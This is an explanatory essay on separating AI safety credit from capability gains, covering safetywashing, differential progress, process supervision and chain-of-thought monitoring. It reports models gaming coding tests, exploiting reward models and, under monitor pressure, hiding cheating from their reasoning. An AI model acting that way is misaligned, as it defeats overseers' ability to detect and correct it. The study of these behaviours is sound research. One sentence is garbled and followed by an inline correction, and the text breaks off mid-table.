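# How to tell safety-motivated AI design choices from capability gains that also help safety

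## Three questions inside "is this safety work?"

AI safety research aims to make harm from AI systems less likely and less severe. Capabilities research aims to make those systems better at reasoning, coding, planning and other tasks. Many techniques make a model both safer and more capable, and their developers often present them as safety work. That label tends to attract grants, publicity and public trust, so it matters in practice how much safety credit these techniques deserve.

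A language model trained to be more truthful makes fewer false statements, so its answers are more useful and mislead fewer users. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model gets more facts right, a calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence, and an honest model asserts only what it believes. Better accuracy is plainly a capability gain, but better calibration and honesty are much less so, since a model that knows little can still admit it. Two developers could therefore report the same rise in truthfulness when one has built a more knowledgeable model and the other a more honest one.

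Asking whether the developer's project "is safety work" mixes up three questions. The first is about motive, or why the developer chose this technique. The second is about effect, or what the technique does to safety beyond what the added capability would have done alone. The third is counterfactual, or what somebody would have built without this work, and when. In the truthfulness case, the developer may sincerely have wanted to reduce misinformation, may have done it mostly by adding knowledge, which is a capability gain, and may have made little counterfactual difference because a competitor with the same plan was only a few months behind.

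The answers can come apart in other ways too:

| Work | Motive | Effect on safety beyond added capability | Likely course of events without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model more truthful by teaching it more facts | Safety | Little | Competitors do the same, because accurate models sell |
| Pretraining on very large datasets | Performance | Unclear: some safety scores rise along with accuracy | Others do it at about the same time |
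| Protecting AI agents against hidden instructions | Largely commercial | Real | Firms build the protection anyway, perhaps later |
| Early research on detecting unusual inputs | Safety | Real, with little gain in accuracy | Cruder detection methods today |

These entries are rough judgements, and the last column is the roughest, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the work. Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before any specialised training. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it among the capability advances that also improve some safety measures. They also hold that methods for detecting unusual inputs are more mature because researchers started early, which is plausible, though they give limited evidence for it.

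The row on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) draws on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose lead writers are Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. They describe worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, so that progress on these problems helps innovation as much as safety. A firm that wants to sell agents has to fix them whatever its managers think about safety.

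A developer's social circle or job title is weak evidence about why they chose a particular design, because safety and capabilities researchers socialize with each other and move between the two camps. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared the AI world to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which people from oil companies go to the same parties as environmental activists and people drift from one side to the other.

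### Terms

General capabilities refer to how well a model does across ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decisions in typical environments. The word "typical" matters because, by the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average across all mathematically possible tasks. "General" can therefore only mean general across the tasks people care about. Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models, and there are benchmarks for safety too.

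A safety property is a feature of a system, such as honesty or resistance to misuse, that lowers the chance or size of harm. Evidence for a safety property differs from evidence for a capability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI researchers, who demonstrate what a system can do, with alignment researchers, who must demonstrate what nobody can make it do. Mainstream work also aims for good average performance, while alignment work has to bound the worst case.

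A formula that Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow from reliability engineering shows how far the two can diverge. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* "nines" of reliability, where

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*).

A system that behaves acceptably 99.9 percent of the time has three nines, and one that does so 99.99 percent of the time has four. Going from three nines to four removes nine out of ten failures, but it raises an average score by only 0.09 percentage points, which most readers of a results table would ignore.

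In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model is a second model that supplies the scores, usually after learning from examples of which outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these preferences.

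The alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by using the safer method. If an ordinary model scores 80 on a coding benchmark and a safer version scores 78, the tax is two points. If the safer version scores 81, the tax is negative. Lowering the tax can itself contribute to safety because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika note, future developers will weigh the downsides of safety features against their benefits and will include more of them when the downsides are small. This is one reason a performance gain does not by itself count against a technique.

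Safetywashing means presenting capability work, knowingly or not, as progress in safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, modeling it on greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. One of Scholl's examples is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that the signs help the environment a little and that some of the people who put them up care about it, but suspected that hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper. So work can have a real benefit and still be presented misleadingly. Scholl's AI example is a company that set out to train models to use every API (the interfaces programs use to exchange data and requests) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing only what was on the company's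 website.

The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect because an outsider can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers have no agreed measure of how much a technique contributes to AI safety. They also disagree about what safety includes. Someone who works on biased or hateful outputs may call that safety work in good faith, and a critic who cares only about catastrophes may call it safetywashing. Without some test of a technique's effect on safety, the accusation becomes a way to win arguments about priorities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later used the word in *Safetywashing*, which examines whether safety benchmarks measure safety progress at all.

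### Differential progress

Any test of effect needs a standard of comparison, and the usual one comes from an older argument about technology in general. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop its development in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop and in what order. He called the resulting policy "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible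 country makes it.

Nielsen (2024) credits Bostrom with the term but not the concept, and the practice is certainly older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the practice to the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States period. They developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a proposal for governments, funders and companies. Their post announcing the preprint distinguishes four kinds of technology. Risk-increasing technologies cause the harm. Safety technologies reduce it by modifying the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less danger, as solar power does.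 The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable". They published the peer-reviewed version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

AI is an awkward case for this approach. Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and mix good with bad. General AI capabilities are about as general-purpose as technology gets. Bostrom's own 2002 paper, for example, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, despite its dangers, because it could help contain other risks such as nanotechnology. Sandberg reports that the AI safety community still debates that argument. Sandberg has no such doubts about AI alignment, and wants safety methods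 for powerful AI to exist before powerful AI does.

Under this principle, a research project should make differential progress, meaning that it improves safety more than capability growth would have by default. The researcher therefore has to show that a new model is safer than the one somebody would have built this year anyway, not just safer than last year's. A project that improves safety only by bringing next year's model forward does not meet this standard. A safeguard also needs to arrive no later than the capability it is meant for, since any delay leaves people exposed.

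### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this principle into advice for people who write machine-learning papers. They are concerned with existential risk (x-risk), meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, but their method doesn't depend on harms being that large.

They start from the claim that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model avoids more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone uses it maliciously or loses control of it. They draw on the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

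Two researchers could each improve model A's score on a safety metric, one producing model B, which has the same general capabilities as A, and the other producing model C, which is more capable. In a paper that reports only the safety metric, B and C could look equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's added capability a capabilities externality, a side effect of work aimed at something else. They regard C's effect on overall safety as less clear than B's because added capability can help or harm.

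Their examples go in both directions. In some, capability work also helps safety. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, makes models more accurate and also improves some measures of robustness and monitoring. A better internal model of the world makes an agent more capable and less likely to cause unintended side effects. An agent that plans over longer periods can reach harder goals, and might also act more prudently and avoid irreversible steps.

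Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example in the other direction is modelling user preferences. Developers often describe this as teaching a model "human values". But users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences in tasks such as summarising text or writing code can amount to making the model smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more durable values instead, such as the factors that moral philosophers study, or goods like knowledge and friendship. Their other example is truthfulness, where they advise researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

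The practical advice is to measure how much the method improves a stated safety metric, then measure its effect on things that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a large image-classification benchmark) or reward in Atari games. The second step is demanding as worded, because it covers whether the method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, not just whether it did so in the experiment. With both measurements, a researcher can say whether the balance between safety and capabilities improved. A more cautious researcher can also show that capabilities hardly changed.

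Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. They plot image models by ImageNet accuracy and by how well each one detects anomalies. The two rise together, so a method that merely raises accuracy also raises the detection score, but leaves the model no safer than it would have been by default. Other methods improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. The plot is more useful than the sketch of models A, B and C because it includes a baseline. Model C might lie well above the trend, and so have made differential progress despite its externality, but we can't tell from the sketch alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika rightly qualify the term "safety-capabilities ratio" with "so to speak", since anomaly detection and accuracy have no common unit.

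They also supply a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to attach to papers that claim to reduce existential risk. Commenting under Scholl's post, Hendrycks offered it as a remedy for safetywashing. It is easier to satisfy with a clever argument than the two measurements are. It does make authors spell out their reasoning, but an imaginative author can find a story in which almost any AI paper reduces risk, and a form with a space for that story may encourage people to write it.

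### Whether safety research must sometimes advance capabilities

Many researchers would object that this standard is too strict, because some safety problems appear only in capable systems. For example, nobody can study how a model reasons about deceiving its overseers until a model is capable of that reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important and neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then study the results. The second point still holds. Four years later, the Singapore Consensus finds that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, so safety researchers will not have to wait long for new capabilities to study.

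If others will produce the capability soon anyway, the externality is unnecessary, but it is also less serious, because the safety researcher only produces the capability slightly earlier. How serious it is depends on how much earlier, which is the counterfactual question again.

Groups that want to lead the race make a bolder version of the objection. They argue that they should build powerful AI before anyone else does because their motives are the best. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any group could reliably keep a large lead, and they are not convinced that a lead would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing leaves researchers less time to make systems at each level of capability safe before the next level arrives. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety. These arguments count much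 more against speeding up the whole field than against a single safety project with a modest side effect on capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they thought the more pressing problem was that many companies had no credible safety effort, and they advised the field to guard against a false sense of security later.

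The objection they do not answer seems to me-free of any appeal to motives or races.

That last sentence came out garbled and should read: "One further objection, which they do not answer, needs no appeal to motives or races."

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests in passing that developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, so alignment problems may hold capabilities back. If so, a safety method that works will speed up AI development by easing that constraint. A rule against all capabilities externalities would then exclude some of the most useful safety research. The milder rule, that safety should improve more than it would have by default, avoids this problem and is the better one to adopt.

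### Who needs which answer

Effect is the first question for a researcher choosing a project. They can often measure it on a small model before committing years to the work, and a project with no differential effect is a poor choice for safety no matter how few other people are working on it.

A funder has more reason to ask the counterfactual question, since a grant for something that companies would have paid for anyway achieves very little. In practice, funders may use a test of effect as a stand-in. The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, ruled out proposals that raise safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard metrics, which companies already have strong reason to improve. The programme also excluded research on securing systems against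 adversaries, which many people would call safety work, so a project outside a funder's scope may still have safety value.

Regulators also need to know about effect, but when they decide whether a company may release a model, they have to consider its total risk, including whatever the added capability contributes. A technique can deserve a lot of credit for improving safety and still leave a model too dangerous to release.

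Motive matters most to the public, because most people can't check a developer's measurements and must decide how far to trust the company with decisions they will never see. If a company adopted a safeguard because it also improved the product, that choice is little evidence of what the company will do when the safer design costs money.

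## Was the promised safety benefit measured? The case of process supervision

A paper that presents a technique as safer often claims several benefits, but its experiments may test only some of them. A reader can find out which by listing each claimed benefit next to the experiment, if any, that tests it. This requires neither access to the model nor an opinion about the developer's sincerity. It should come before trying to separate a safety effect from a capability effect, because that is impossible if the safety effect was never measured.

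Process supervision is a good case for practising this distinction. OpenAI presented it in 2023 as both safer and better for maths. Other developers later dropped it or adapted it for their own reasons, and researchers have learned a lot about what happens when training rewards a model's written reasoning.

### A right answer by a wrong step

Language models solve many problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. When developers train a model to reason this way, outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision rewards each step.

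Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes:

1. The digit 6 appears above and below the line, so cancel it.
2. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but the method is invalid. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Under outcome supervision, a program compares 1/4 with the answer key and gives full reward, so training makes the whole solution more likely, including the invalid cancellation. Under process supervision, a grader marks step 1 as wrong, so the solution earns little reward despite its correct answer.

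Step labels also give more information about wrong answers. If a model's only mistake is in the last of ten steps, an outcome label shows only that the solution failed, while step labels show that the first nine steps were correct and the tenth was wrong. So the same labels can discourage bad reasoning, which sounds like a safety benefit, and help a model learn faster, which is plainly a capability gain.

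People can't grade every solution that a model produces in training, so developers collect labels for a sample of solutions and train a reward model on them. An outcome-supervised reward model predicts whether a solution reaches the right answer, while a process-supervised one predicts whether each step is correct.

### Counting the hidden errors

The first thorough comparison came from DeepMind. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured two kinds of error on grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the steps on 200 correctly answered problems per model.

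One of their examples resembles the 16/64 case. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues trained one version of their model by rewarding correct final answers and another by having it imitate solutions written by people, which they count as a form of process supervision. Final-answer error was almost the same, at 23.5 percent for the outcome-trained version and 22.3 percent for the imitation-trained version. Trace error, which measures mistakes in the reasoning, was 19.8 percent for the outcome-trained version and 11.4 percent for the imitation-trained version. Checking only the final answers would have missed this difference. But the measurement is noisy because the annotators often disagreed. If a mistake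 counts when only one annotator finds it, trace error is 31.7 percent for the outcome-trained version and 18.0 percent for the imitation-trained version. If both annotators must find a mistake, the figures are 7.9 and 4.8 percent.

The evidence that the step labels caused the improvement is also weaker than it first looks. In a further test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and a reward model helped to choose one. For the model trained to imitate human solutions, trace error fell to 3.5 percent with a process-supervised reward model and 4.4 percent with an outcome-supervised one, a difference well within the noise. The outcome-supervised reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85 percent) than with the final-answer labels (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier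 for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

Uesato and colleagues also argued for a benefit that they did not test, and they listed the argument among the motivations "yet to be empirically validated". A model rewarded for outcomes can gain by tampering with the feedback. For example, an assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction might nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage the nudging.

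So the 2022 work measured one safety-relevant property, hidden reasoning errors, and was open about the property it had only argued for.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They trained a version of GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF to write solutions one step per line. Human labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions were chosen because the current reward model rated them highly even though their final answers were wrong. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient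 as choosing at random.

The process-supervised reward model gives each step a probability *p* of being correct, and the score of a solution with *n* steps is the product

*score* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a solution a score of about 0.85. If the last probability drops to 0.10, the score falls to about 0.09, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

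For each test problem the GPT-4 model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked its final answer. The process-supervised reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. The outcome-supervised one did only slightly better than majority voting, which simply takes the most common answer and needs no reward model at all. Lightman and colleagues also tried 234 questions from recent exams, which the model could not have seen in its original training data, with 100 solutions per question:

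| Exam | Process-supervised | Outcome-supervised | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

These two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. They think this also explains the near-tie in 2022, since a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage appears with more step labels.

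This is strong evidence about capability, but two features of the design limit what it can show about safety. First, Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the new reward, so the experiment shows how well a grader picks among solutions from an unchanged model, not what happens to a model's reasoning once training rewards it. Second, the program that computed the final score checked only answers, so the bogus simplification of 16/64 would have counted as a success. They did not repeat the human count of hidden errors from the year before.

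### The claims beside the experiments

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of this work, credits the technique with "an important alignment benefit". It also opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread, because the step labels went to the reward model. Here are the benefits that the announcement and the paper assert, with the evidence that existed at the time:

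| Asserted benefit | Test by Lightman and colleagues | Test by Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | Yes, a clear gain | Yes, little difference |
| Fewer right answers by wrong steps | None | Yes, fewer on grade-school problems |
| Direct reward for reasoning that people endorse | None: true of the labels by design | None: true by design |
| More interpretable reasoning | None | Only indirectly, through trace error |
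| Less risk that a model learns to exploit its reward | None | None: argument only |
| Wider adoption of a safer method | None: a forecast | None |

The row on direct reward describes the procedure, not a result. Labellers endorsed the steps they marked as correct, but that doesn't show whether a model trained on their labels *reasons* in ways people endorse or only *writes* things people endorse. Much of the later trouble came from the difference between the two.

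OpenAI's best-known claim was that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", at least in maths. Showing that a safer method also performs better requires measuring both safety and performance. Nobody would have called the same accuracy gain a negative tax if it had come from a larger reward model. Lightman and colleagues measured only performance, and relied on argument and the 2022 result for safety.

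Some early readers of the announcement noticed this. One commented online that the experiments were about getting more capability out of a model and touched on safety only by analogy. Another asked what an aligned or unaligned chain of thought would look like in a maths problem. A third remarked sarcastically how surprising it was that more careful and more expensive feedback had produced better results. Lightman and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to the extra information in step labels, which show exactly where a solution went wrong, so it can be explained without reference to safety. The complaint is fair to the 2023 experiments, but it overlooks the reasoning errors that DeepMind's annotators had already counted.

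In its announcement, OpenAI partly answered this by arguing that developers are more likely to use a safety method that also improves performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point about adoption. This is a good argument, but it only works if the method is safer. If rewarding written reasoning turned out to have a harmful side effect, the performance gain would lead more developers to use the method and spread that side effect too.

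### Process supervision as a capability method

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained mainly on outcomes. To train the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a program that rewarded only correct final answers and a simple format, not the content of the reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

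*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers tried process-supervised reward models and dropped them for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model under heavy training learns to exploit the reward model, which the developer then has to keep retraining. The researchers still thought these reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

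None of these reasons concerned safety. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and wanted it to find its own. OpenAI had counted following a human-approved process as a safety advantage, so the two companies judged the same property in opposite ways.

With its reasoning left alone, R1-Zero produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, a small positive tax. This intervention differs from grading maths steps, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 result, but it does show that making reasoning readable can lower performance.

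Models trained on outcomes also still reached right answers by wrong steps. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students with competition experience check solutions by R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained on outcomes. Across 146 problems, 80.1 percent of the answers were correct, but only 39.7 percent of the solutions were sound. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none of them by valid reasoning. The students marked strictly and counted a guess from a pattern as a fault, as a competition judge would. The study had no process-supervised model for comparison, so it shows that the problem persisted in early 2025 but not that process supervision would have fixed it.

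Researchers have since found ways around some of DeepSeek's difficulties. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tencent, use a process-supervised reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. Training then gives partial reward to the steps before the mistake and discourages what follows. They argue that a numerical score for every step is noisy and hard to check, while the first error has a definite location.

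Liu and colleagues had good evidence that failed attempts contain useful steps. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88 percent included at least one correct step. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but solved the problem at least once when restarted from the correct opening of one of those attempts. The full method beat both outcome-only rewards and earlier uses of process-supervised reward models on several maths benchmarks. Unlike the 2023 experiment, it trained the model that writes the solutions. They present the method as a way to improve reasoning and claim no alignment benefit. As with any other capability method, one could express the gain as the extra training compute needed to reach the same accuracy without it.

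### What happens when training rewards the reasoning

Meanwhile, written reasoning had acquired a new use, called chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they act, and a second model can read these for signs of misbehaviour. This works only as long as the reasoning helps predict what the model will do.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in training that sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. OpenAI then used the monitor in training, lowering the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but almost none of the cheating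 that remained was visible in its reasoning.

A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by behaving better or by no longer writing about the bad behaviour, and training rewards both. The monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning, so one that also saw the actions would have been harder to get past. OpenAI still recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models, even though light pressure had improved performance. Bowen Baker, one of the researchers on this work, had also co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

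The 2025 experiment did not directly refute the safety claims of 2023. Step labels in maths reward correct mathematics, and the written solution is itself what people want. In the 2025 experiment, the penalty applied to reasoning that served as evidence of the model's conduct. None of these studies tested whether training a model on maths step labels made its reasoning on other tasks less informative.

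However, the 2025 result counts heavily against the general argument. OpenAI argued in 2023 that rewarding a human-approved process makes reasoning more interpretable, without distinguishing the steps of a proof from a statement of intent. Uesato and colleagues had already identified the argument's weakness in 2022, when they cautioned that a written trace does not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, especially where deception is possible.

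By mid-2025 this caution was close to a shared position. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring models' chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Their co-authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, among them Baker and Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the 2022 DeepMind study. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives the practical reason for the caution. The company had read models' reasoning to study whether they covertly pursue goals of their own, and this method works only if training has put no pressure on that reasoning. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI describes an "ongoing commitment" not to apply such pressure directly to its frontier reasoning models.

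Some developers have nonetheless trained against their models' chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports Anthropic's case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading the reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, and it doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. DeepSeek trained against the CoT deliberately, at least for R1. Its helpfulness reward considered only the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning.

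Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers should train on reasoning, provided they reward the right thing. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict than it would be from the question alone. It uses no monitor during training, so the model isn't trained to fool a particular one. A penalty also discourages the model from giving its words a private meaning.

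Anwar and colleagues tried this on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. After training for brevity had damaged one model's reasoning, the method recovered 56 percent of the loss on a set of hard science questions while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition maths it recovered only 24 percent. With another model, which had learned to cheat without showing it, a monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent with few extra false alarms. This is a large improvement, but most of the cheating still went undetected. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal things selectively.

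The kind of pressure matters too. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) covers three fairly small models trained to reason more briefly. Their reasoning mostly became a less faithful account of how they reached their answers, but they still acknowledged misleading influences about as often as before. Whether shorter reasoning is "less transparent" therefore depends on the measure.

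Better measures at least exist now. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring two things: legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. Anwar and colleagues have a language model score each from 0 to 4 and take the geometric mean,

*monitorability* = √(*legibility* × *coverage*),

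so that perfectly clear reasoning with most of the substance missing (4 and 1) scores 2, and not the 2.5 of an ordinary average. These scores can mislead, since a clear and complete-looking explanation may still be false. But they come close to the experiment that the 2023 claim about interpretable reasoning called for. One would train one model on step rewards and another on final answers, then compare how well readers can follow each and predict what it does. Human raters could have done a version of this in 2023, as DeepMind's annotators had been reading reasoning traces the year before.

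### What an observer could have said in 2023

The finding that step labels produce a better grader of maths solutions has held up, and later arguments have been about cost and how to use such a grader in training. The assessment of safety has changed considerably. In 2023 OpenAI listed direct reward on the chain of thought as an advantage of process supervision, but two years later it warned developers against strong forms of such reward. The capability claim was based on an experiment designed to test it, but most of the safety claims were based on an argument about models that nobody had yet trained.

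The lack of an experiment does not show that process supervision lacks the promised benefit. The argument about tampering may well be right, and the later work on monitoring does not refute it. A claim in 2023 that process supervision had no safety value would have ignored the hidden errors that Uesato and colleagues counted. Measured benefits also need careful interpretation, because fewer mistakes in grade-school maths are weak evidence about how a model behaves when it has something to gain by leaving things out of its reasoning.

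The evidence at the time showed that process supervision trains better graders of maths solutions. On easy problems, models taught from worked human solutions also seemed to make fewer hidden errors at about the same accuracy. But nobody had yet tested whether rewarding a model's reasoning makes that reasoning a better guide to the model's behaviour. A careful observer could have given some safety credit for the fewer errors and asked for that test before giving any more.

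## Does the safety score only track general capability?

A developer can measure a safety benefit carefully and still deserve little safety credit for it, because training a larger model might have raised the score just as much. One way to check is to measure how closely safety scores follow general capabilities across many existing models. Ren, Basart and colleagues made this a standard calculation in 2024 and found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely followed capability. The calculation is a good way to spot doubtful safety claims, but it describes benchmarks rather than techniques, and people can easily overinterpret it.

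In 2023, OpenAI reported that process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, improved maths results. Two of the twelve tests that Ren, Basart and colleagues use to measure general capability consist of maths problems, so by their standard these improvements were capability gains, whatever else the feedback might have done. Ren and colleagues also complain that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight", a term for supervising models that outperform their supervisors, to describe step-by-step feedback that improves maths scores.

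### From twelve benchmarks to one capabilities score

The calculation starts with a table of results, the benchmark matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues used 26 chat models (models fine-tuned for conversation) and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and maths. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because typical scores on a hard maths test and an easy common-sense test are very different. After rescaling, a value of 1 on any benchmark means one standard deviation above the average model.

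Next, they combine the twelve columns into one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. The list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and the score of model *i* is

*capabilities score*ᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.

In other words, they multiply each of the model's twelve rescaled results by its weight and add them up. With only two, positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.41. If the correlation were *r*, the score would capture (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation in the table, which is 80 percent when *r* is 0.6.

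In the real data, the first component captured 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. Scores on this component ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the study, asked why the researchers hadn't simply averaged the benchmarks. One of them replied that principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but expected a plain average to lead to much the same conclusions.

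The last step compares the capabilities score with a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ignores the scores themselves and considers only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. It is 1 when the two orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues call it the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, here 80%. This doesn't mean that capability makes up 80% of the safety score.

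The paper suggests two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. The maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is in that range is about as close to capability as one capability test is to another. The paper calls any correlation below 40% low, which is a convention and not a statistical threshold.

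### Similar subjects, opposite results

The table gives some of the correlations for chat models. Ren, Basart and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
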